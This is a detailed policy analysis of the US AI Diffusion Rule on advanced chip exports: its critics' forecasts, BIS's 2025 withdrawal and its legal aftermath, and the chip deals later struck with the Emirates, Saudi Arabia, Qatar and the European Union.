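Harithas also expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, enough for about 450,000 H100s. Chip companies saw this as a large market that the rule would shrink, while the rule's supporters saw a Chinese company getting access abroad to chips it could not buy at home.

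Glueck made the most extreme forecast. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), written about a leaked draft, he said BIS had shrunk the global chip market for American companies by 80%. He did not show a calculation, and the figure is implausible. The United States and the 18 allies had more than three quarters of the world's AI data-center capacity. If sales follow capacity, American companies would have lost less than a quarter of the market even if they sold nothing elsewhere.

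In *America Last?* (2025), he also misread the 7% limit. He divided the 25% of its computing power that a universal VEU could place in tier 2 by the 7% limit for one country, and concluded that the company could serve only about three and a half countries. But that is the smallest number of countries that would use up the 25%. A company that put 1% of its computing power in each country could serve 25.

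Glueck's objection to using percentages at all was stronger. A company could raise its limit abroad by adding chips in the United States that only ran video games, but the risk of smuggling from Malaysia depends on the chips in Malaysia. Heim told ChinaTalk that the percentages put America and its partners first, which makes sense as industrial policy but does not answer Glueck's point about security.

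The Semiconductor Industry Association thought it unfair that India and Luxembourg had the same cap. Goodrich defended the cap as generous for any country, since a tier 2 country could build a supercomputer as large as a new American one for modeling nuclear weapons, which had 44,000 chips. That answers the complaint for Luxembourg but does little to answer it for India, whose large technology industry needs chips for ordinary business.

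Better chips would also have made the limits tighter. The association reported that the TPP of some members' products had almost quadrupled over two years. Harithas calculated that a cap of 50,000 H100s equaled about 13,200 GB300s, and Patel and colleagues noted that one company could use up that cap with a single cluster costing about $1 billion. Heim agreed that BIS would have to keep updating its thresholds, but the rule had no schedule for doing so.

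### Whether BIS could run the system

The association doubted that BIS had the staff to administer the rule. Its doubt grew when the Trump administration cut the bureau's budget for the year by 10.5%, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Microsoft and Anthropic disagreed about the caps, but both asked for more resources for BIS.

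Heim expected the rule to reduce some of the licensing work. Microsoft had needed a license for every shipment to the United Arab Emirates, and a universal approval would have replaced these with one application. This would have saved work for countries that already needed licenses, but Poland and Malaysia had not needed them before, so applications from their buyers would have been new work.

The association complained that BIS might count the same chip several times. The companion rule for chip factories presumed that many unfinished chips were powerful AI chips, so each move between countries for cutting, testing and packaging could use up part of a cap. But only licensed shipments counted, and the rule had an exception for manufacturing, so most of these moves presumably would not have counted. The association made a narrower, stronger point that the exception did not cover repair and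 maintenance, so a company sending back a faulty chip could need a license.

The association also warned of a "global oligopoly" of large cloud companies, and Patel and colleagues called the rule regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Yet Microsoft campaigned against the caps, and Export Compliance Daily listed Google among the rule's critics. Perhaps the two companies valued new markets more than protection from small rivals. Goodrich's explanation was that no industry welcomes a new regulator.

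### The choice of countries

Companies objected to the list of allies almost as widely as to the caps, but in less detail. Glueck pointed out that BIS had put Israel in the same tier as Yemen. He also wrote that the leaked draft had named 20 allies, including Switzerland and Poland, and asked what those two countries had done to be removed in the two weeks before publication.

The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to use its existing country groups, which exporters already knew. The association said that more than 20 NATO allies were in tier 2. The correct number is 19, because 13 of NATO's 32 members, counting the United States, were in tier 1.

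Singapore could buy American F-35 fighter jets but not unlimited chips. Patel and colleagues thought this showed how strongly Washington suspected smuggling through Singapore. That suspicion could explain why Singapore faced a license requirement, but not why Portugal faced the same one.

Some tier 2 countries gained from the rule. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, who had needed a license for any number of H100s, could now place small orders without one.

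### The security conditions

The security conditions on data centers and their operators met the least resistance from large companies. Microsoft supported certified, secure data centers and strict duties on their operators, and wanted BIS to strengthen both. American cloud companies had experience with FedRAMP, so complying would cost them less than it would a new competitor. Goodrich doubted that a small cloud company in Nepal would get through the process, though he also asked whether such a company should be building an AI data center.

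Glueck, the main opponent, wrote that no data center outside the United States met FedRAMP High, because one of its controls requires the data center to be on US territory or under US jurisdiction. Taken literally, that control would have made it impossible to join a program designed for foreign data centers. BIS presumably meant companies to meet only the other controls, but a company investing billions of dollars would have wanted BIS to confirm that in writing.

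He was less accurate in saying that the conditions undid the exemption for the 18 allies, because most buyers from those countries did not have to meet them at home.

Patel and colleagues also objected that cloud companies would have to monitor what customers did with clusters of more than about 10,000 chips, to make sure that nobody was training a controlled model for China. A bank or drug company that rented such a cluster could no longer keep its work fully private from its provider.

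Support for the conditions continued after the rule was rescinded. When the next administration was preparing a replacement, Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked it to keep "robust security guardrails on overseas data centers". They also wanted to keep the incentives for companies to locate most of their computing power for frontier model training in the United States.

### Would Chinese suppliers fill the gap?

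Nearly every critic predicted that buyers would turn to China. Microsoft compared the situation to 5G networks, where Chinese companies had won much of the world market. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that other critics feared the rule would help Chinese AI, just as US export limits on unmanned aircraft had arguably helped Chinese drones.

Goodrich replied that China could not make enough AI chips for itself. Nobody had found a data center outside China with Chinese-made chips equal to 10,000 or 20,000 H100s. Heim had searched a database of about 700 AI systems, 260 of them with hardware information, and found two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. Buyers would also have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic added that only about 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were free of defects, and that the newer 910C did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200.

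Glueck answered that a buyer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. That works for a country with cheap electricity, but only if China has the extra chips to sell. The argument got more attention after January 20, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* observed that US policy had gone from "extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt" within a week. But a Chinese company's success in making a very good model did not show that Huawei could export chips.

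Harithas agreed that Huawei could not replace Nvidia soon, but worried that Tier 2 countries might gradually build a modest AI industry of their own, relying on open models, to reduce their dependence on Washington. BIS did not control published weights, so the rule gave these countries a reason to prefer open models, and Chinese developers were the largest contributors to these. He thought forbidding countries to try to reach the frontier was very different from telling them they were unlikely to get there.

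### How the forecasts have fared

No one can check most predictions about the caps, because companies never had to comply with them. The assumption about Chinese supply is easier to test, and evidence through early 2026 mostly supports Goodrich and Heim. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Chinese companies had more than 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips on order in 2025. Nvidia had weakened the H20 to comply with US controls, so such large orders suggest that Chinese chipmakers were not meeting domestic demand. Huawei had also stockpiled chip parts and high-bandwidth memory before controls took effect, so its output partly depended on supplies it could not easily replace.

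Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden White House official, told the Senate in December 2025 that Chinese AI developers were still making up for a shortage of computing power. But he also described China as "doubling down on AI diffusion" abroad (Chhabra 2025). His testimony fits Harithas's concern about models better than it fits the companies' forecasts about chips.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how the US government reopened a route in January 2026 for Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. When Chinese companies can buy American chips, Huawei has more of its output left to export. Goodrich had suggested a year earlier that China could use H20s at home and send a few of its own chips to showcase projects abroad.

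*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) took the opposite view, suggesting that demand for chips might fall so far that limits on tier 2 would become useless and "only alienating". That forecast has held up poorly. In January 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations reported severe shortages across the AI chip supply chain, especially of high-bandwidth memory.

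## May 2025: the announced withdrawal and its legal effect

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and his administration announced its first chip agreements there.

BIS explained its decision in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), saying that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". "Dozens" was an understatement, since a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) put the number of second-tier countries at about 120.

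The last reason matches what Polish ministers had been saying since January. But BIS did not name any country it had treated unfairly, and it did not address its own earlier argument that some risk of theft and diversion remained even with trustworthy buyers. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" without saying how a country would qualify. Poland could conclude that its cap was gone, but it did not yet know whether it would count as a trusted country.

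### The alternatives under discussion

Officials had been debating changes for weeks. In *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules*, Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported in April, citing three sources, that they might drop the tiers, a change that could make chips a stronger tool in trade talks. The leading alternative was a worldwide licensing system with agreements between governments. Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in Trump's first term, called the plan "still a work in progress", according to Verdict, which also reported that officials were considering a different limit for small orders.

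An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) set out a wider range of options. The administration could keep country tiers, tighten controls even on allies to preserve an American monopoly, repeal the rule without replacing it, or negotiate with governments one at a time. Negotiation offered Poland a way out of tier 2 but was riskier for Germany. Under a worldwide system without tiers, Germany might have needed an agreement to get the access that the AI Diffusion Rule had given it in return for a signature.

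By May 8, the administration was leaning toward a new version of the rule that focused on direct negotiations with countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025). Officials also intended to restrict countries that had diverted chips to China, including Malaysia and Thailand, but had not decided what to do about model weights. Bloomberg warned that companies could have to follow dozens of separate policies. Nvidia's shares rose 3.1% on the news.

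A plan to restrict Malaysia and Thailand over chip diversion would have met the allies' main objection better than the tiers did, since BIS had put Poland under the same cap as Malaysia without accusing Poland of anything. But in the press release, BIS promised only a regulation to formalize the rescission and a replacement rule at some later date.

### The rule stayed in the regulations

Because a press release cannot amend a regulation, BIS had to publish another rule in the Federal Register, where it had published the original, to remove the AI Diffusion Rule from the EAR. The rule had legally been in effect since January.

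BIS described the status of the rescission inconsistently. In a PDF dated May 12, it said it had "initiated" a rescission, and on its website the next day it said it had "announced" one. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) records that, in the government's Spring 2025 agenda of planned regulations, BIS said it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule. Companies therefore could not be sure that BIS would rescind all of it. In January 2026, the Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun the process. BIS sent a draft rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The formal rescission took effect on November 19, 2026, 18 months after the announcement.

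Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether BIS had followed the Congressional Review Act, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect, and Congress can then use a special procedure to reject it. The Commerce Department argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

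GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), its decision of May 12. It treated the planned rescission and the order not to enforce as separate acts. The rescission was unfinished, so GAO had nothing to review. The order was final, applied to every company and suspended duties that remained legally in effect, so GAO classed it as a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress.

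The decision changed little in practice. GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything, as the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. But the decision confirmed how weak the allies' relief was, since Kessler could have restored Poland's cap by telling his staff to start enforcing the rule again, without issuing a new regulation or notifying the Polish government.

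### What companies had to do

For most purposes, BIS went back to the licensing rules of 2024. An exporter needed a license to send H100s to about 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) summarizes the position before November 2026. The text of the regulations and BIS's practice then differed as follows:

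| Buyer of 5,000 H100s after May 15, 2025 | Text of the regulations | What BIS enforced |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No license if the buyer signed the certification | No license |
| Polish company in Poland | License, counted against Poland's cap | No license |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | License, counted against the Saudi cap | License under the 2023 policy |
| Chinese-owned company in Germany | License, with a presumption of denial | License, but BIS confirmed this only in May 2026 |

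An exporter selling to the Polish company was breaking the regulations as written, though BIS had publicly said it would not act. Pillsbury noted that the government has five years to bring a case, so it could seek a penalty for a June 2025 sale until June 2030, well into the next presidential term. Reliance on the press release would be a good defense, but Pillsbury still advised companies to check their sales against the rule.

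The risk extended beyond the seller. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to use, finance or service a controlled item if they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. On a strict reading, this covered the Polish company, its bank and the firm repairing its servers.

The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, which had made it easier to sell to Saudi buyers, was still in the regulations. BIS did not say in the press release whether sellers could use it, so a cautious seller would have applied for a license.

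A data center in an allied country gained less, because it had never faced a cap. The German company no longer had to sign a certification before buying, or ask BIS before selling its old H100s to a university in Portugal. A French company storing a controlled American model in Lyon no longer had to prepare for the security conditions due in January 2026. BIS offered no guidance for companies that had already signed a certification or spent money to comply.

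Companies that had planned to seek VEU status had the least reason to continue. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that universal and national approvals remained in the rule's text until the formal rescission. But an operator in Poland or Malaysia would have been applying for relief from a license requirement that BIS no longer enforced. American cloud companies could also ignore the 7% limit for a single country, and Bloomberg named Oracle, which had a large expansion in Malaysia, as a likely beneficiary.

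Data center operators in Riyadh or Hanoi still needed licenses, so advance approval would have been useful to them. But qualifying under the rule's text meant building windowless server rooms and hiring an American-approved auditor to satisfy a policy that Kessler had called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", so waiting made more sense. BIS thus gave up its main means of getting foreign data centers to accept American security standards, even though Microsoft had wanted to strengthen that part of the rule.

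### The headquarters test after the announcement

For the strongest chips, the 2023 headquarters test had become part of the worldwide license requirement. When BIS said it would not enforce that requirement, exporters did not know whether the test still applied.

The test had stayed in its original section of the EAR for weaker data-center chips. On the loosest reading, a seller would have needed a license to send one of these weaker chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not to send an H100 or one of its much faster successors.

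BIS answered more than a year later, on May 31, 2026. It said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement through the new provision. It would enforce the worldwide requirement only for buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirements had "been in place since 2023".

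That fairly describes what BIS had intended, but exporters had to guess at it. Reuters reported in *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (NTD, 2026) that advanced chips may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year. BIS also told "bona fide operators" of data centers, a term it did not define, that the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips. This relief suggests that BIS thought some operators had received chips without the necessary license.

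The guidance left sellers in allied countries worse off than in 2024. Under the 2023 provision, a seller violated the rule only if it knew that the buyer was Chinese-owned. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the provision BIS now relied on requires no such knowledge. If a German reseller had supplied a cloud company in Frankfurt without discovering that its parent was in Hangzhou, BIS could penalize the reseller under a paragraph of the rule that it had promised not to enforce.

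The withdrawal raised a similar doubt about the companion rule for chip factories. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, supported the withdrawal but asked BIS to clarify that the companion rule still applied. He thought it had become unclear whether a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC could ship unpackaged advanced chips to unapproved designers outside China.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

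BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. None was a regulation, but under the EAR a company's liability often depends on what it knew. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explained that the documents gave exporters "knowledge" that could create a license requirement where none had applied before.

The first, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), covered advanced Chinese AI chips and named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that such chips were probably subject to the EAR, because Chinese companies probably designed them with American software or had them made on machines based on American technology. The companies therefore probably needed BIS licenses to send the design to the factory and the finished chip back to the designer. Without those licenses, making the chip broke US law,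 and General Prohibition 10 barred everyone else from using it.

BIS addressed the warning to companies "in the United States and abroad" and said penalties could include imprisonment. For example, a Dutch hospital that bought a Huawei AI server could have violated US law by switching it on, even if Dutch law allowed the purchase. To be safe, the hospital would have had to confirm with its supplier that BIS had authorized both the transfer of the chip's design and the finished chip's return, which few suppliers could have shown. BIS made an exception for obtaining a chip solely to test what it could do.

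The guidance had little immediate effect on allies, because hardly anyone outside China was using the chips it covered. It mattered more as a response to the prediction that buyers would turn to Huawei if Washington limited their access to Nvidia chips. BIS removed the limits on Nvidia chips for most countries and, on the same day, warned all of them against using Huawei's.

### Training models for Chinese companies

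The second document dealt with renting out chips. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, as WilmerHale recalls. In its policy statement, BIS (2025) did not withdraw that advice outright. It listed three situations in which training an AI model for a company from China or another arms-embargoed country might require a license:

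- a supplier sends chips to a data center that will use them for such training;
- a data center that already has the chips turns them over to such training;
- an American citizen or company supports the training.

In each case, a license could be required only if the company also knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A Swedish cloud provider that trained a shopping model for a Chinese retailer would therefore not normally have needed a license. BIS's press release described the statement as covering both training and running Chinese models, but the statement covers only training.

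BIS also warned that, even without a violation, it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models for Chinese clients if those models "could support" military uses. The Swedish provider could therefore have lost its supply of American chips while obeying every American and Swedish rule. It had to judge what BIS might consider a danger, and the safest course was to refuse large Chinese training jobs.

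### Signs of diversion

BIS's third document, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), listed 11 warning signs and seven checks for sellers. Some were specific and useful. One warning sign, for example, was that a data center could not confirm it had enough power and cooling for the servers it had ordered.

Other warning signs would have applied to most of the industry. BIS told sellers to be suspicious of customers that had bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or whose purchases had grown significantly since then. A new AI factory in Poland would have fit the first description, and an established cloud company in Frankfurt would have fit the second. BIS also treated it as a warning sign if a cloud provider could not affirm that it had no users from China, although serving such users was often legal.

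BIS asked sellers to obtain a written statement from the data center and recommended a visit or an independent audit. Cloud companies were to attest that they were not training models for companies from arms-embargoed countries. BIS also wanted extra scrutiny of data centers with at least 10 megawatts for advanced chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is:

10,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 7,100 H100s

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a German buyer could have bought 16,000 H100s before its seller had to report to BIS. The new checks were voluntary, but a customer's refusal to answer could be a warning sign. The law firm A&O Shearman noted that failing to check could increase a penalty.

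BIS asked for these checks especially on customers outside Country Group A:1, an older list of most Wassenaar Arrangement members. That list includes Poland as well as Germany, but not Taiwan, which was one of the 18 allies in the January rule.

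## May 2025 to 2026: chip terms negotiated country by country

On May 15, 2025, the day companies would have had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of a data center campus far larger than the rule's country cap would have allowed. The United Arab Emirates had been in tier 2, under the same cap as Poland, and now had its own agreement with the United States. Over the next 18 months, the Trump administration also reached agreements with the European Union, Saudi Arabia and Qatar that covered chips. In early 2026, officials tried to turn the Gulf terms into a general rule, but BIS withdrew the draft.

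### The agreement with the Emirates

The campus is to have 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, starting with 1 gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it and will operate it with American partners. Lennart Heim, the RAND researcher who had defended the AI Diffusion Rule, estimated that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, as The National (2025) reported. By the conversion Harithas used for the rule's allocations, that is:

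2,500,000 × 320,000 ÷ 141,000 ≈ 5.7 million H100s

The cap for the whole country through 2027 had been about 50,000.

In return, the Emirates promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments agreed to improve data centers' checks on their customers. They reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers.

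The public has seen little of the agreement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is a four-paragraph summary that refers to "robust US security standards" without naming any. It also provides for a joint working group within 30 days to monitor progress, and for work to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States.

The United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished. An earlier American plan called for about 100,000 a year in total. TechInformed reported that the arrangement would run at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030.

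The Emirates also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and agreed to match the value of the chip shipments dollar for dollar. At the earlier price of $30,000 per chip, a full year's quota would require:

500,000 × $30,000 = $15 billion

Over ten years that is $150 billion, about a tenth of the pledge. Newer chips cost more, but even at twice the price, the matching would account for only about a fifth of it. The Emirates had not broken the pledge down into projects, so the formula probably mattered most for timing. Commerce could hold back each batch of licenses until the Emirates had made definite plans to invest.

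### From announcement to licenses

The first licenses took four months, and Microsoft says it was the first company to get them from the Trump administration, in September 2025. They covered GB300 chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. That is about 19,000 H100s, since an A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly under a third of an H100's speed. The Biden administration had already let Microsoft build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country.

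By October, BIS had also licensed several billion dollars' worth of chips for Oracle and other American companies with projects in the Emirates. An American official told Bloomberg that these licenses came after the Emirates had made concrete plans for matching investment. Oracle's permission to ship chips to its own data center thus depended partly on the Emirati government's spending.

G42 waited until November 19, six months after the ceremony in Abu Dhabi. On that day, Commerce authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Using Harithas's conversion again:

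35,000 × 320,000 ÷ 84,000 ≈ 133,000 H100s

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a national VEU could have installed 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 170,000 by the middle of 2026. The two companies therefore received about as much computing power as the rule would have allowed them if BIS had approved them. But under the rule, the companies and the public could have read the security conditions beforehand.

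### License-free chips for named companies

In July 2026 BIS went further and exempted certain buyers in the Emirates from licensing. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the full text of the new rule. BIS moved the country into group A:5, which normally ends the license requirement for advanced chips, but kept the requirement for the Emirates and exempted three kinds of buyers:

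- Emirati government agencies, though not state-owned companies;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI;
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until April 6, 2027.

The final recipient and every end user have to be on the list. BIS set no limit on how many chips they can buy and published no security conditions for them, though it noted that its usual restrictions on end uses and end users still applied. The list has an address column to help exporters identify the Emirati companies, but BIS left it blank for both.

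Other companies can apply to join the list. The secretary of commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy have no stated role, although BIS had planned to consult them on country allocations under the AI Diffusion Rule. Poland never had such a procedure for joining tier 1, though the Emirati procedure admits companies, not countries.

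To keep their status after 270 days, G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" or apply like anyone else. BIS did not define "U.S. companies." If moving the legal headquarters were enough, the two could qualify without changing their owners or managers. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the Emirates' national security adviser.

The exemption was also legally untidy because BIS had not finished removing the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, a law firm's analysis published on Mondaq, explains that BIS rewrote the license requirement only for weaker data-center chips. For stronger ones such as the H100, BIS said only that it would not enforce the January 2025 requirement against the listed buyers. G42's freedom to buy the best chips therefore depended on a promise not to enforce the rule, much like Poland's.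 BIS gave the Emirati license requirement and its exception a firmer legal basis in November 2026, when it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's terms followed a similar order, starting with investment. On May 13, 2025, the day BIS announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, Trump announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the commitment to nearly $1 trillion when he visited Washington in November, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening the U.S*.

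During that visit the two governments signed a memorandum on AI. It gives Saudi Arabia access to American systems in exchange for a promise that adversaries will not be able to use them, according to Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025). Commerce approved Humain's chips the next day. The timing suggests that the investment helped secure the approval, but the reports of dollar-for-dollar matching concern only the Emirates.

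Humain still depended on the US government after receiving an approval. In October 2026 the company expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes a first batch of 18,000 chips and plans for 27,000 more, which still needed American approval. Humain had no exemption like the one G42 had received in July.

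Qatar waited longest for a chip agreement. It agreed to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion in May 2025, but its chip agreement came only on November 23, 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026; SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American companies' data centers in Qatar. The security terms cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers, and BIS is to monitor compliance.

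Qatar's own company can therefore get a third of the chips, compared with a fifth for G42 under the Emirati framework. The department did not say which chips it meant. If QAI bought 100,000 GB300s, it would have the equivalent of about 380,000 H100s, more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have let any national VEU install in one country by the end of 2027.

The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) called this larger than the approvals for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which it put at 35,000 chips each. That comparison leaves out the licenses for American companies in the Emirates and the plan for 500,000 chips a year there. With those included, the Emirati agreement is still by far the largest.

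### What the European Union agreed to

The EU's terms formed part of a trade agreement. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), published on August 21, the EU declared three things about chips and technology security:

- it intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centers;
- it plans to work with the United States to adopt and maintain security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern";
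- the United States, for its part, will try to facilitate the exports once the requirements are in place.

Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025) reported that the EU "will match U.S. security requirements". The US-EU statement is weaker than that, since the EU only planned to work toward such requirements and did not list any. None of the statement is legally binding, as the German Marshall Fund (2025) pointed out.

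The purchase is also a smaller commitment than it seems. At $30,000 per chip, $40 billion buys about 1.3 million chips, less than three times the number of Nvidia Hopper chips Microsoft bought in 2024. The EU set no date for reaching the total. Private companies buy most of Europe's AI chips, and the Commission cannot order them to buy any. If ordinary purchases count, European companies and American cloud providers could reach $40 billion without any change in policy.

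The United States had little left to offer in exchange for new EU security requirements. Most German and Polish companies could already buy H100s without a license, whether or not the EU adopted the requirements, so the American promise to facilitate exports gave the Commission hardly any reason to hurry. The EU mainly got tariff relief in return, including a 15% ceiling on tariffs on European semiconductors.

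The agreement settled one European grievance, at least on paper, because the Commission negotiated for all 27 members and the terms treat Germany and Poland the same. But the requirements could be stricter for Germany than the certification in the AI Diffusion Rule. That depends largely on whether the EU models them on its own export controls or on something like the American data center conditions.

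### Agreements that hardly touch chip access

President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips, models and cloud services for foreign buyers and offers those groups government support, including help with financing. The program does not set terms for buying chips. The packages must comply with existing export controls, so a Saudi buyer still needs a license for its chips.

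The United States signed technology memoranda with the United Kingdom in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in October. The governments agreed to cooperate on AI research and exports, but set no chip quantities or data center security standards. All three countries had been among the 18 allies, so they had little reason to negotiate over access to chips. In December the United States suspended work under the British memorandum over wider trade disputes, but the suspension did not affect British chip buyers.

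In December 2025, the United States and a group of partners signed the Pax Silica declaration on the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. The signatories promised to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern, but signing did not entitle a country to any chips. Singapore was one of the first to sign, but BIS still put it under a new license requirement in November 2026.

### How the terms compare

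| | Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the partner promised | Measures against diversion, customer checks, American operators, matching investment | To keep adversaries from using US technology; nearly $1 trillion of investment overall | Controls on physical and remote access, customer checks | To buy $40 billion of chips and work toward US-aligned security requirements |
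| Legal force | Licenses and the July 2026 rule bind companies; the framework's force is unclear | Humain's license binds it; the memorandum's force is unclear | Unclear apart from the licenses to come | None |
| Published text | Framework summary, full July 2026 rule | Summaries | Announcement | Full statement |
| Who checks | BIS and a joint working group | BIS | BIS | Nobody named |
| What the US gave | Up to 500,000 chips a year, later exemptions for named buyers | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Tariff limits, help with exports |

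The Gulf security terms and Supplement No. 10 of the AI Diffusion Rule both cover physical security, reporting and the identity of customers. The supplement also required companies to end their dependence on Chinese chips and networking equipment. G42 had promised to divest from Huawei before it received any chips under the agreement, and Humain publicly vowed not to buy Huawei equipment, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*.

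Some of this predates both policies. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) begins its overview of the Gulf initiatives with the 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42, in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a contract between companies, though they consulted the US and UAE governments on it. They agreed to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks. The AI Diffusion Rule had similar aims, but it asked governments for assurances without specifying their content, whereas Microsoft and G42 had already written specific commitments into a binding contract by April 2024.

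The AI Diffusion Rule had covered annual outside audits, limits on training the largest models and verification of where the chips are. The announcements on the Emirates and Qatar mention none of these, though individual licenses may contain equivalent terms. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said his company had to meet "very strict conditions" to get its licenses. But a Malaysian company seeking an agreement like G42's could not look up the requirements it would have to meet.

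The requirement for American operators serves both security and commerce. BIS can inspect and punish an American cloud company more easily than an Emirati one, and an American company can refuse Chinese customers on Washington's instructions. The revenue also goes to the American company. The AI Diffusion Rule had also favored American and allied companies, but only for storing controlled model weights. The Gulf agreements extend the preference to most of the chips, but at the Abu Dhabi campus only American operators receive it. A German cloud company would need approval as one of the other providers.

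Lutnick described this as a general policy a few weeks after the Gulf trip, when he told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator". That condition would have been far stricter for Germany than anything in the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS never applied it there.

The investment terms are purely commercial. Investing in the United States does not make it harder to smuggle chips out of the Emirates, and the AI Diffusion Rule had nothing like the matching formula. Money also flows from the United States to the Emirates, where Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. The company stresses that it did not raise this money there.

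### Secrecy

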